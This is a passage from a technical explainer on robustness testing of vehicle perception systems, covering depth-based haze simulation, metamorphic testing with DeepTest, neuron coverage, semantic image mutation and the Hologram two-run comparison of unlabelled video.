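| 160 m | 62% | 20% |

Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, which is ln 20/β, or about 3/β. A β of 0.01 gives a visibility of 300 metres, which would count as fog in a weather report. Fog begins below one kilometre, which corresponds to a β of about 0.003.

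Many tools that simulate haze ignore distance. *DeepCert* (2021), a method for checking the robustness of image classifiers, treats haze as uniform and blends the whole picture with one colour, at a strength from 0 (the unaltered picture) to 1 (only the colour). NRTK, a current software toolkit for robustness tests, has a haze function, described in its *Haze Simulation Module*, that accepts a map of distances but by default treats every pixel as equally far away.

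This simplification can produce errors in either direction. Suppose the haze has a brightness of 220 and β = 0.01. A person in dark clothing, with a brightness of 60, stands 20 metres away in front of equally dark trees at 80 metres. In clear air, the person and the trees have no contrast. In haze, the person's brightness rises to 89 and the trees' to 148, so the person's outline becomes visible. Uniform haze set to the right strength for 20 metres raises both to 89, so the person remains invisible.

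If the person instead wears pale clothing with a brightness of 200, the contrast with the trees is 140 levels in clear air and 56 in the haze, because the haze makes the trees much paler. Uniform haze of the same strength leaves 115 levels, about twice as many as it should. A detector could therefore pass the test with uniform haze and still miss this person on the road.

### Measuring distance with two cameras

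Two cameras side by side see a nearby object in noticeably different positions and a distant one in almost the same position. If the cameras are B metres apart and the object shifts by δ pixels between their pictures, its distance is

d = F × B / δ.

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras 30 centimetres apart, F × B is 600. An object at 20 metres shifts by 30 pixels and one at 80 metres by 7.5. Software finds the shift by matching small patches of one picture with patches of the other.

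A matching error of half a pixel changes the estimated distance by about 0.3 metres at 20 metres and by about 5 metres at 80 metres. This hardly affects the haze, because with β = 0.01 an error of 5 metres changes the remaining contrast by about 5 percent of its value.

Larger errors occur along the outlines of objects, where one camera sees a strip of background that the nearer object hides from the other. The software has nothing to match there and may give part of the person the distance of the trees behind. In the example above, that part would have a brightness of 148 beside a body with a brightness of 89. This would add a false edge around the person, which could itself cause the detector to fail. An engineer should check the distance map along the outline before attributing the failure to the detector.

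A recording from a single camera has no second picture to match, but software can estimate distances from one image. This makes depth-based haze possible for much more video, though errors in the estimates carry over into the haze. The estimates also have to be consistent from frame to frame, or the haze will flicker. *RobustSpring*, a benchmark for software that estimates motion and distance, keeps its perturbations consistent over time, between the two stereo cameras and with depth.

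### When the picture alone is enough

Stereo recordings are less common than ordinary video, so a test that doesn't need them would be much easier to use. Pezzementi and colleagues found that they could in some cases predict a detector's robustness to the depth-based perturbations without depth information. The formulas give an idea of when this should work.

With the misfocused camera, the blur disc is 2.4 pixels wide at 10 metres and 2.9 at 80, so applying one blur to the whole picture is a good approximation for people in that range. It is a poor approximation for a child 3 metres from the car. *DeepCert* lists grease and water drops on the lens as other causes of blur. These bend light before it enters the lens, so the blur they cause depends little on the object's distance. A blur that ignores depth is again adequate, although a single drop covers only part of the picture.

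Uniform haze is accurate around a person whose background is at nearly the same distance, such as an orchard worker in front of a row of trees or a pedestrian walking beside a wall. The tester sets the blend strength to 1 − exp(−βd), where d is the distance to the person. Uniform haze is inaccurate for a pedestrian crossing in front of a long open road, as in the example of the pale clothing, which is a very common situation for a car.

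Uniform haze may correctly show which of two detectors copes better with haze, even if the results are wrong for particular people. To find out whether a detector will find one particular pedestrian, an engineer needs the distances.

### Weak edges inside a neural network

Weaker image edges produce weaker responses from the filters in a network's early layers. For example, a simple filter might subtract the brightness of the pixel on the left from that of the pixel on the right. Its response to a sharp edge of 100 levels is 100, which drops to 68 after a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 and to 26 with σ = 3.

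Networks usually pass such responses through a function that sets everything below some value to zero. If that value is 30 for this filter, the sharp edge produces an output of 70, the slightly blurred edge produces 38, and the strongly blurred edge produces zero. Later layers that combine edges into legs and shoulders then receive a weaker signal or none. This is one way a gradual change in the picture can make a score fall suddenly.

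However, a neural network also has filters for colours and textures, and its later layers draw on larger areas of the picture. A filter that compares two points 10 pixels apart, on either side of the same edge, still gives 90 at σ = 3. Training determines how much the network depends on each kind of filter. Testers therefore can't predict from the slope of an edge whether a given detector will miss a given person, and have to run the detector.

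Uniform haze removes almost no information. Anyone who knows the blend's strength ε and colour C can recover the original from the hazed image I′ as (I′ − εC)/(1 − ε), apart from small rounding errors. The person's outline stays in the same place, and every edge weakens by the same factor. If a detector misses someone under mild uniform haze, it has failed to use information that is still in the picture. Strong blur, however, can erase fine details beyond recovery, so a miss may be unavoidable.

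*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (2019) cites experiments by Dodge and Karam in which people recognised blurred and noisy images better than convolutional networks did, even after the networks had extra training on blur or noise. It also cites Geirhos and colleagues, who found that training on one corruption did not make networks robust to others. Both groups tested networks that classify whole images, so the results may not apply fully to detectors. Still, an engineer who retrains a detector on Gaussian blur should test it again with defocus and haze before assuming that the weakness has gone.

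## DeepTest and semantic mutation: judging altered images without new labels

Pezzementi and colleagues could check results on their blurred and hazy pictures against the original hand-drawn boxes, because neither blur nor haze moves a person. Other alterations, such as shifting a picture sideways or adding a car, make the old labels wrong, and relabelling by hand is slow. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, cite an average of more than 90 minutes to label every pixel of one street scene. A test oracle is any method of deciding whether a program's output is right, and a tester who generates thousands of altered images needs one that doesn't require a person to look at each image.

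### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing, a technique from the 1990s, checks a program's outputs against a rule that relates them, instead of against known right answers. Tian, Jana and colleagues illustrate it in *DeepTest* (2017) with a program p that adds two numbers. For any a and b, p(a, b) should equal p(a, 0) + p(b, 0), and a tester can check this without knowing the sum. The rule does not catch every bug, since a program that always returned twice the sum would also pass.

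For a perception system f and an image x, let T be the alteration of the image and S the change that T should cause in the output. The metamorphic relation is

f(T(x)) = S(f(x)).

If S changes nothing, the output is invariant under T. If S changes the output to match the change in the image, the output is equivariant. Hu, Salay and colleagues point out in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* that one alteration can require both invariance and equivariance, because a detector has several outputs. When an object moves within the picture, its box should move by the same amount, but its class and the size of its box should not change.

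| Alteration | Must stay the same | Must change |
|---|---|---|
| Mild blur or noise | Objects, classes, boxes | Nothing |
| Shift by 30 pixels to the right | Objects, classes, box sizes | Left side of each box, from x to x + 30 |
| Mirroring a picture W pixels wide | Objects, classes, box sizes | Left side of a box w pixels wide, from x to W − x − w |
| Enlargement k times from the top left corner | Objects, classes | Positions and sizes, multiplied by k |

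Each relation has exceptions that the tester must exclude. For example, shifting the image can push a pedestrian out of the picture, and mirroring it turns a "no left turn" sign into a "no right turn" sign.

Exact equality is also too strict for boxes, so testers can use intersection over union (IoU) again. Suppose a detector draws a box 40 pixels wide around a pedestrian, with its left side at pixel 500. After a 30-pixel shift to the right, the left side should be at 530. A box at 540 has an IoU of 0.6 with the expected box and passes the usual threshold of 0.5. If the detector leaves the box at 500, the IoU is 0.14 and the relation fails.

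The relation needs no labels, but a failure does not show which of the two outputs is wrong. Hologram uses the same principle to compare two runs on unlabelled fleet video.

### How DeepTest searches for errors

Tian and colleagues built DeepTest to test networks that turn camera images directly into a steering angle. They chose three entries from a public competition that Udacity, an online school, had organised:

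- Rambo, which came second, merges three convolutional networks and works on the differences between consecutive images.
- Chauffeur, which came third, adds a second network that draws on features of the previous 100 images.
- Epoch, which came sixth, is a single convolutional network. No trained version was public, so Tian and colleagues trained it themselves.

DeepTest alters images in nine ways: brightness, contrast, blur, shift, enlargement, shear (a slant), rotation, fog and rain. Shifts range from 10 to 100 pixels and rotations from 3 to 30 degrees. The fog and rain come from Photoshop filters.

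The basic metamorphic relation is that the steering angle should stay about the same when the image is altered. This is reasonable for fog but doubtful for a large sideways shift. The shifted image resembles the view from a car that has drifted or turned slightly, and a good driver would steer back, so the angle should arguably be equivariant, meaning that it changes in a corresponding way with the shift.

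There are too many combinations of alterations to try them all, so DeepTest uses neuron coverage to choose among them. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced this measure by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage says little about a neural network, because nearly every image passes through the same lines. Neuron coverage is instead the share of the network's neurons, its individual computing units, that become active on at least one test image:

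neuron coverage = activated neurons / all neurons.

In DeepTest, a neuron counts as activated if its output, scaled relative to the rest of its layer, exceeds 0.2. The program applies two random alterations to an image and keeps the result if it activates neurons that no earlier image had activated. It then alters the new image further, favouring the kinds of alteration that have just worked. After a set number of failed attempts on one image, it moves on to the next.

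A hundred unaltered images activated 46 percent of the neurons in Chauffeur's convolutional network. Seven thousand copies, each with a single alteration, raised this to 75 percent, and the guided search reached 88 percent with only 254 images. In one of Rambo's networks, the unaltered images already activated 97 percent of the neurons, so the search could add very little.

### What counts as a steering error

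No single steering angle is correct for a given image, so Tian and colleagues allowed some deviation. Let θ̂ be the human steering label for the original image and θₜ the network's output for the altered copy. The copy passes if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ is a tolerance that the tester sets. The formula therefore doesn't dispense with labels. It reuses the old ones, on the assumption that the alteration has not changed the right answer.

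DeepTest's main results use λ = 5, which allows large deviations. Angles are scaled so that 1 stands for the maximum of 25 degrees, and Rambo's MSE was 0.05. If that error is in the same units, Rambo could deviate from the label by √(5 × 0.05) = 0.5, or 12.5 degrees, and still pass. Epoch, with an MSE of 0.10, could deviate by almost 18 degrees, so the test was most lenient for the least accurate of the three networks.

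The formula also places no condition on the original output, so a network that was already 15 degrees off could fail the test even if the alteration had no effect. This was probably uncommon, because the mean squared error was 0.035 on the originals of the failing images, compared with 0.41 on the altered copies.

For simple alterations, Tian and colleagues added a filter that counted errors only at settings where the network's average error stayed within ε = 0.03 of its original value. This removes large rotations, where the old label may no longer be right. It also removes any setting at which the network fails on most images, even though such failures could be a serious weakness in the network. They did not apply the filter to fog, rain or guided combinations.

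| Errors at λ = 5 | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple alterations | 152 | 129 | 49 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Guided combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 |
| False alarms found by hand | 26 | 14 | 90 |

The total is 6,339 errors, and Rambo in fog accounts for 65 percent of them. Most of those probably come from one weakness, so the total is a poor guide to how many faults an engineer would have to fix. The total also depends heavily on λ. Simple alterations produced 23,391 errors at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. Errors in fog fell much less, from 9,018 to 2,801, so they are better evidence of a real problem.

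Tian and colleagues reviewed the reported errors and judged 130 of them, about 2 percent, to be false alarms in which the steering was safe. They acknowledge that this judgement was subjective. The share was higher for guided combinations, at 46 of 820, or about 6 percent, perhaps because applying several alterations to one image is more likely to change what counts as correct steering.

DeepTest also retrained Epoch on foggy and rainy copies of the images. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The training and test images came from a random split of the same recording, so many test images must have had nearly identical neighbours in the training set. The improvement on a different road could be much smaller.

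### Does neuron coverage help?

Tian and colleagues justified the guided search by showing that neuron coverage is correlated with steering angle. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. Even a strong correlation would show only that different neurons are active when the car steers differently, not that images with higher coverage reveal more errors. The guided search found just 13 percent of the errors in the table, and Tian and colleagues did not compare it with equally strong combinations chosen at random.

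Later researchers tested the idea more directly, with mostly unfavourable results. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) summarises work by Yan and colleagues, who retrained networks on images from a coverage-guided search. This raised coverage without improving the networks' quality. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that adding a reward for coverage to an adversarial method made the method worse.

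Most of this work used small images of digits or single objects. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner studied person detection, a task closer to driving. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on about 10,000 pictures of crowds and set aside another 5,000 to search for errors. They altered these pictures, for example by mirroring them or changing their brightness or sharpness, and adjusted the bounding boxes to match. They counted an altered picture as a bug if the detector's average precision, a summary of its accuracy over all thresholds, fell to 60 percent of the original value or less, or to 30 percent or less in some runs.

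For some of the detectors, a bug also had to increase neuron coverage or one of two related measures. Pavlitskaya and colleagues then retrained the detector with the bugs added to its training set. The table gives the average relative improvement in precision:

| Test pictures | Bugs had to raise coverage | No coverage condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Corrupted, e.g. by noise or fog | 36.7% | 39.3% |
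| Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |

The coverage condition made no meaningful difference. Its small advantage in two rows may be chance, because the averages without it come from only two retrained detectors. The study also lacks a control group retrained on the same number of extra pictures chosen at random, so some of the improvement, particularly on unaltered pictures, may come from having more training data. This does not affect the comparison between the columns much, since both groups received extra pictures.

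NLC, one of the more elaborate measures proposed since, replaces the activation threshold with the variance of each neuron's output and the covariances between neurons. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set tests at least as much.

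NLC ignores any image that doesn't raise its value. This rule was meant to prevent the problem, but it makes the result depend on the order of the images. In this example, the result is 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42 percent from order alone. They still hope for a better measure, but engineers currently have little reason to prefer a coverage-guided search to a random one.

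### Changing the scene and its labels together

DeepTest alters how a scene looks but adds nothing to it. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan developed semantic mutation, which changes the contents of a real picture and updates the labels to match. A test case is a pair (x, L), where L is the ground truth for image x. A mutation has one part T for the image and another part S for the labels, and the system f passes if

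f(T(x)) ≈ S(L).

The test has the same form as before, but its reference is the hand-made ground truth instead of the system's own earlier output. It can therefore show that the output for the new picture is wrong, provided the picture is plausible.

Woodlief and colleagues used Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes in which people have labelled every pixel. Their program can change the colour of a car, add a car or add a pedestrian. To add a car, it cuts one out of another Cityscapes picture along the labelled outline, pastes it into the new scene at the same pixel coordinates, and relabels those pixels as "car". Several checks keep the result plausible:

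- **Visibility.** The car must not have been partly hidden in its original picture, and its longest side must measure at least 100 pixels. For pedestrians the minimum is 50.
- **Perspective.** The vanishing points of the two scenes, where parallel lines such as lane borders seem to meet, must lie in the same quarter of the picture. The car then has roughly the right size for its position.
- **Position.** The lower left corner of the car's box must be on the road.
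- **Brightness.** The median brightness of the car must be within about 2 percent of that of the area it covers.

The program generated 150,000 pictures, 50,000 for each type of mutation. Generating them takes about 19 hours on one computer, based on the average times Woodlief and colleagues measured. Labelling the same number of new pictures by hand, at 90 minutes each, would take 225,000 hours.

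They ran the pictures through five leading segmentation systems, which assign a class to every pixel. They counted an inconsistency whenever the share of correctly classified pixels fell by at least one percentage point. They found 1,210 inconsistencies in 884 pictures, or 0.6 percent of the total. Added cars caused 877 of them, added pedestrians 280 and colour changes 53. In one example, an added car hid part of a truck, and the EfficientPS system labelled much of the rest of the truck as a building. The two systems with the best scores on the ordinary benchmark had the most inconsistencies.

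Many of the pictures were implausible. The three researchers inspected every picture that caused a drop of 5 points or more, and a tenth of those that caused smaller drops, and rejected any that at least one of them found unrealistic. Among pictures that caused drops of 5 to 10 points, they rejected between 47 and 75 percent for four systems and none for the fifth. Some of the added cars were too small for their position, and one covered a person walking a dog. The program also adds no shadows, and a system that misjudges a car without a shadow may have no trouble with a real one. An engineer therefore has to inspect the failures before acting on them. Woodlief and colleagues consider this acceptable because there are only a few hundred failures and each takes seconds to inspect.

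The one-point limit is a larger problem for road safety. A Cityscapes picture has about 2.1 million pixels, so a system must get about 21,000 of them wrong to reach the limit. A pedestrian 200 pixels tall covers perhaps 8,000, so the system could miss this person without the test recording an inconsistency. This may partly explain why added pedestrians caused so few inconsistencies. Counting missed objects instead of pixels would solve the problem.

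The method is also limited to adding objects that someone has already photographed and labelled. Cityscapes has no label for crashed cars, so the program cannot search for one to paste into a scene. Moving or removing an object is harder than adding one, because the program must fill in whatever was behind it. Reconstructing the scene in three dimensions is another way to make such changes.

### When a miss is excusable

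Testers need to set a limit on the severity of perturbations before they run the test. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss a missed pedestrian by arguing that the perturbation was too strong for anyone to find the person.

Hu and colleagues, a group centred on the University of Toronto, proposed basing this limit on human performance. If an alteration does not affect what a person recognises, it should not affect what the software recognises either. A program can look for the limit by making the alteration more severe step by step and checking each image with a formula that predicts what people can see.

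The Toronto proposal includes a small demonstration with random noise added to a street scene. According to the formula, the noise was invisible up to a variance of 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLOv4 misclassified a sign as a traffic light, but it also detected a car that it had missed in the original image.

The upper limit of 0.067 on the variance looks too high. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is common, that is a standard deviation of 0.26, or about 66 of the 256 brightness levels, which most people would notice immediately. Formulas like this need to be checked with real viewers.

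Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, did this with about 2,000 participants, who had to recognise cars in altered pictures. The eight alterations included defocus, frost, brightness and noise. The same setting can affect two pictures differently, since extra brightness may help in a dark picture and harm a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measured severity by its effect on each picture:

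Δ = 1 − VIF.

VIF is an established estimate of how much of the original image's visual information survives, and a perfect copy scores 1. Δ is set to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture.

The experiment gave a limit on Δ for each of two requirements. For frost, a system's accuracy must not fall as long as Δ is at most 0.84, and a tester needs ground truth to check this. For Δ up to 0.91, the system must also keep giving the same answers as before at the required rate, whether or not they are right. Hu and colleagues tested 13 whole-image classification networks against these requirements and report finding weaknesses that existing methods had missed.

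These limits do not apply directly to driving. People can recognise a car that fills the picture through much more blur than they can a pedestrian 20 pixels tall, so a tester would need new experiments for small and distant objects. Drivers also see movement, which can reveal a person nobody would find in a single frame.

A more basic problem is that people and cameras fail under different conditions. A uniform haze of strength 0.98 reduces a contrast of 100 brightness levels to 2, which a person would hardly notice on a screen, but software can amplify the difference if the image has little noise. Under a limit based on human vision, a detector could miss something that was still in the data without the miss counting as an error.

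A person looking at a damaged recording may also see much less than a driver would have seen on the road. A water drop on the lens can hide a pedestrian so that nobody can find her in the recording, even though a driver looking through a clean windscreen would have seen her easily. Under the human limit, this miss correctly does not count as a detector error, but the vehicle still needs another sensor that can detect her, or software that recognises the blocked view and slows the vehicle down.

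## Hologram: running unlabelled video twice

Woodlief and colleagues started with pictures that people had already labelled pixel by pixel, but most video from test vehicles has no labels. According to Ansys Advantage, the company magazine that carried *Safety in Sight*, a car with five cameras records more than 24 terabytes a day, and labelling one hour of driving takes a person about 800 hours. Edge Case Research, which Koopman and Michael Wagner founded in Pittsburgh in 2014, designed Hologram to find weaknesses without those labels. It runs the same video through a perception system twice, once as recorded and once slightly altered, and picks out the frames where the results differ.

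### The cost of labels

The 800-hour figure is a rough estimate that Carol Reiley, a co-founder of the self-driving start-up Drive.ai, gave to IEEE Spectrum. Junko Yoshida cited it in an EE Times article about Hologram, which MfgRobots also published as *Unlocking AI Value with Unlabeled Data*. An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, so the estimate works out to about 27 seconds per frame, which is plausible for drawing a box around every vehicle, pedestrian, sign and traffic light.

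The number is still one executive's estimate. Drive.ai had an interest in making the problem look large because it was developing software to speed up labelling. Ansys (2020) repeated the number in a blog post without measuring it. The estimate is at least six years old and predates today's labelling software.

Full-scale development requires a million labelled frames a month, according to Ansys Advantage. At 27 seconds each, labelling them would take about 7,400 hours, or 46 people working full time, and would cover just over nine hours of video from one camera. Even if labelling took a tenth of that time, no developer could label everything its fleet records.

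Hologram avoids only part of the manual work. Engineers still have to look at the frames it flags and label any they want to use for retraining.

### From a map of Pittsburgh to SCADE Vision

Edge Case Research conceived Hologram in 2018 as a more ambitious project than it became. Briodagh (2018), in *Edge Case Research and Kaarta Accelerate Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes a plan to map Pittsburgh's streets in 3D and then vary the lighting, weather and positions of cars and pedestrians in recorded scenes. Wagner spoke of millions of test cases for a single street. The company said it had already found cases in which leading detectors lost track of people crossing the road, but Briodagh does not report how many.

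The version Ansys sold makes much simpler changes, such as blurring or sharpening the picture. Ansys launched it in September 2019 as SCADE Vision, according to FenderBender's *ANSYS 2019 R3 Expands Autonomous Vehicles Solution* (2019). SCADE is Ansys's family of tools for embedded software, the programs that run inside machines such as cars and aircraft.

It is unclear whether SCADE Vision is still for sale. Ansys, which now belongs to the chip-design software maker Synopsys, does not list it in *Embedded Software Development*, an overview updated for the July 2025 release. The company's account of its latest release, *Advancing Embedded Software With 2026 R1 SCADE and Scade One Solutions* (Carter, 2026), does not list it either. A reseller's undated page, Econ Engineering's *SCADE Vision*, still offers it. Ansys may have withdrawn the product or may only have stopped promoting it. Edge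 Case Research was in business in October 2024, when it announced a new chief executive and made Wagner chief product officer (*Edge Case Appoints Nathan Parker as New Chief Executive Officer*).

### The procedure

The published descriptions agree on the main steps, which begin with the basic perturbation test and add ways to analyse its results.

1. **Run both versions.** The tool stores the detections from the original video as a baseline, then repeats the run on the perturbed copy. Ansys says that it typically blurs the pictures, while the EE Times article describes added noise.
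2. **Match the detections.** The tool pairs the boxes from the two runs and ignores minor disturbances.
3. **Mark the larger ones.** A chart of the trip shows baseline detections as grey bars, weak detections as orange bars and suspected false negatives as red bars. Boxes in matching colours appear in the video, with green for the baseline.
4. **Look backwards and forwards in time.** An analyst follows an object through earlier and later frames to see whether its detection was steady.
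5. **Tag triggering conditions.** The analyst attaches descriptions such as "glare", "low contrast" or "leaves in background" to the flagged objects, then looks for patterns and for similar objects elsewhere in the archive.

The process can be automatic only up to step 3, and a person has to do the rest. Some marketing overstates the automation. For example, Mistral Solutions, another reseller, claims on its page *ANSYS SCADE Vision* that the tool finds weaknesses with no manual oversight.

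Edge Case Research and Ansys have not published the details that determine which frames an engineer sees. Ansys mentions "several defect analysis algorithms" without naming them, and Koopman called the company's methods its "secret sauces". The missing details include:

- the exact perturbations and their severities;
- how closely two boxes must overlap to count as the same object;
- how large a disturbance must be to count as a weak detection;
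- how the tool infers a false negative without ground truth.

A patent application with a November 2018 priority date fits the procedure well. Its abstract, in the European Patent Office's *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception System Quality* (2022), describes altering at least one of a pair of sensor data streams and comparing the two resulting lists of detections. The application's link to Edge Case Research is unconfirmed, and the abstract gives no rule for matching detections either.

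The matching rule can change the result. If a pedestrian's box shifts under blur until its IoU with the baseline box is 0.45, the pedestrian counts as matched under a threshold of 0.4 but missed under a threshold of 0.5. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023), a paper from RWTH Aachen University, argues that claims about object perception become more reliable and comparable when testers spell out such rules. Without knowing the rules, an outsider cannot check Hologram's counts or compare them with another tool's.

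### Six frames of one pedestrian

In an invented example of this comparison, a pedestrian walks along a pavement, and the detector reports objects that score at least 0.5. Assume that the tool marks a detection as weak if its score drops by more than 0.2 in the blurred copy, and that the pedestrian's boxes from the two runs overlap almost perfectly in every frame.

| Frame | Score in the original | Score in the copy | Drop | Result |
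|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 | No mark |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.10 | No mark |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.27 | Weak |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 | Weak, lost in the copy |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.43 | Weak, lost in the copy |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.16 | No mark |

In the original run, the score stays between 0.81 and 0.83, so an engineer who saw only that run would move on. The copy shows that something about frames 3 to 5 makes the detection fragile. When the engineer opens those frames, she sees the pedestrian passing a hedge about as dark as his jacket and tags the frames accordingly.

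The system found the pedestrian in all six original frames, so the table contains no false negative in the recorded video. Even in the copy, the system misses him in only two frames, or 67 milliseconds, a gap a tracker could easily fill. The example is useful because the hedge may cause a longer failure elsewhere.

The tool can record the scores of 0.41 and 0.38 only if it can read the detector's output before the threshold removes low-scoring entries. The final list of objects would show that the pedestrian was missing, but not how close the detector came to reporting him.

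### From a weak detection to a real miss

Many things besides blur can reduce the contrast between a person and a hedge, such as a darker jacket, a greater distance or a cloudy sky. If a slight blur lowers the score by 0.43 in front of the hedge but by only 0.04 in front of a plain wall, the detector has little margin for pedestrians in front of hedges. Another pedestrian, farther away and in front of a thicker hedge, may score below the threshold without any blur.

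The engineer can therefore search the archive for people in front of hedges and check the original runs for misses. Someone still has to confirm each miss by eye, but has to check only a few hundred frames rather than millions. In the abstract of a keynote talk, *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Koopman claims that Hologram finds context-dependent false negatives in unlabelled video in practice. One of the company's examples is a person beside a light pole. The abstract does not give the number of false negatives found or of unsuccessful searches.

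The argument assumes that blur and natural changes weaken the same features in the network. This is reasonable for blur and distance, since both remove fine detail. It is less certain for blur and glare, because Geirhos and colleagues found that training networks on one corruption did not protect them against others. The engineer should treat "hedges" as a hypothesis until she finds misses in unaltered video.

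Following an object through time can reveal a miss more directly. Ansys Advantage describes a box that flickers orange in a few frames before it turns green and stays green, which suggests that the system could not reliably detect the object when it entered the scene. If the system first reports a pedestrian in frame 61, but an analyst stepping backwards can recognise her as far back as frame 21, the system missed her for 40 frames. That is 1.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 18 metres. The car cannot make this check as it drives because the check requires later frames. The analyst must make sure that a parked van did not hide her in the earlier frames.

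Engineers can automate part of this. In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues propose Timed Quality Temporal Logic, a formal language for rules about how detections should behave over space and time. A tester might require, for example, that any pedestrian with a score above 0.7 stay on the list for the next five frames unless he leaves the picture. A program can check this rule on a single run without labels. It would catch flickering detections in the original video, but not the pedestrian in front of the hedge, whose score in that video was steady.

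### The yellow vest and the stop sign

In the finding that Ansys Advantage describes most fully, a detector repeatedly and correctly identified pedestrians along a city street but failed to detect a worker at a construction site. The worker's neon yellow vest made him or her harder to detect because the training data contained no such clothing. This may be the same case as the weakness to yellow clothing that Koopman reports from his team's early tests.

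The explanation is plausible, but Ansys Advantage gives no evidence that rules out others. Barriers, machines and people's unusual postures at a construction site could also cause the misses. An engineer could test whether colour is the cause by recolouring the vest in the recording, much as Woodlief and colleagues recoloured cars. If the detector finds the same worker in a grey vest, the colour caused the miss. She could also add pictures of vests to the training data and check whether the misses stop.

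Ansys Advantage also describes a stop sign that appears in several scenes, becomes a weak detection, disappears, reappears and repeats the pattern. It gives this as an example of a systematic error rather than a one-off, and suggests glare, low contrast or a busy background such as leaves as possible triggers. A picture in the EE Times article shows Hologram displaying a missed stop sign, with a noisy background as the triggering condition. If an analyst suspects leaves, SCADE Vision can find other stop signs in front of leafy trees so the analyst can check whether the perception system detects them reliably.

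That comparison also needs the signs that caused no trouble. Suppose the tool flags 25 stop signs, and 18 of them, or 72 percent, stand in front of leaves. If 72 percent of all stop signs in this leafy suburb stand in front of leaves, then leaves are no more common among flagged signs than among the rest. If only 30 percent of all the signs did, the same 18 would point to a real problem. An analyst who tags only flagged objects cannot tell these situations apart.

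Besides debugging, analysts can use the tags for the quantitative analyses in Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF), a standard for hazards that arise even though no part is broken. The vest and stop sign examples don't include the numbers such an analysis would need. Both are anecdotes from companies selling the tool, and show only that such failures occur.

### When the two runs agree

Most perception tests compare the system under test with an independent reference. Usually, a reference system observes the same scene at the same time (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021). Hologram compares only the system's own outputs from two runs, which limits what the comparison can reveal.

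Take an invented archive with 1,000 pedestrians:

| | Found in the copy | Missed in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in the original** | 950 | 30 |
| **Missed in the original** | 5 | 15 |

Suppose the original run also reported some pedestrians who were not there, and the blur happens to remove 40 of these false positives. The runs then disagree in 75 cases: those 40, 30 real pedestrians with weak detections, and only five false negatives in the recorded video. The tool can reveal these five because the altered copy made the person easier to detect. This does happen. YOLOv4, for example, found one car only after Hu and colleagues had added noise.

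The system missed 20 pedestrians in the original video. It also missed 15 of them in the perturbed version, so comparing the two outputs does not reveal those errors. These may well be the most dangerous misses, because a pedestrian the system misses in both versions will probably stay undetected as the car approaches.

A tester might hope to estimate their number from the other three. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond in this way, by counting how many fish from one catch turn up again in another. If the two runs missed people independently, the number missed by both would be about

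30 × 5 / 950 ≈ 0.16,

so the tester would conclude that there were practically no steady misses. The true number is 15. The estimate fails because both runs use the same network, which has the same gaps in its training each time.

The detector could easily have missed the worker in the yellow vest in both runs. If the network had never learned to associate such clothing with people, blurring the vest would not have helped. Hologram may have caught the case because the detector recognised him weakly in a few frames, but Ansys Advantage does not explain how the failure was discovered.

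Another limitation is that the second run may depend on the first. According to Ansys, the tool makes the second run when the scene contains objects of interest, such as pedestrians or cars. If the system under test has to detect those objects in its first run, a street that is empty except for one pedestrian it missed never gets a second run. The tool would then also miss some of the five cases in which the altered copy reveals a person.

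Finding objects that the system consistently misses requires information from outside it. A lidar on the same vehicle may show a solid object where the camera system reports nothing, and a different detector may catch objects that this one misses. People can also label a small random sample of frames. At 27 seconds per frame, labelling a thousand would take about seven and a half hours.

### Fresh noise and a drop on the lens

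The effect of a perturbation also depends on how it changes from one frame to the next. Suppose that some effect hides a pedestrian in 20 percent of frames on average. If it is random noise, drawn afresh for each frame, and the misses are independent, the chance that it hides her for 15 frames in a row, or half a second, is

0.2¹⁵ ≈ 0.00000000003,

or about one in 30 billion. If it is a drop of water on the lens that either covers her for the whole half second or not at all, the chance is 20 percent. The average number of missed frames is three out of 15 in both cases. But a tracker can usually bridge short, scattered gaps, whereas the drop may remove the pedestrian for long enough to affect braking.

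Different causes therefore call for different behaviour over time:

| Cause | From frame to frame | Where in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | New in every frame | Everywhere |
| Drop or dirt on the lens | Lasts until something removes it | Nearly fixed |
| Wrong focus | Constant until the focus changes | Depends on distance |
| Haze | Changes slowly | Depends on distance |
| Low sun | Lasts while the car keeps its heading | Moves when the car turns |

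Testers can also produce noise between the two extremes. Let nₜ be the noise added to one pixel in frame t, and εₜ fresh noise with the same average strength. The formula

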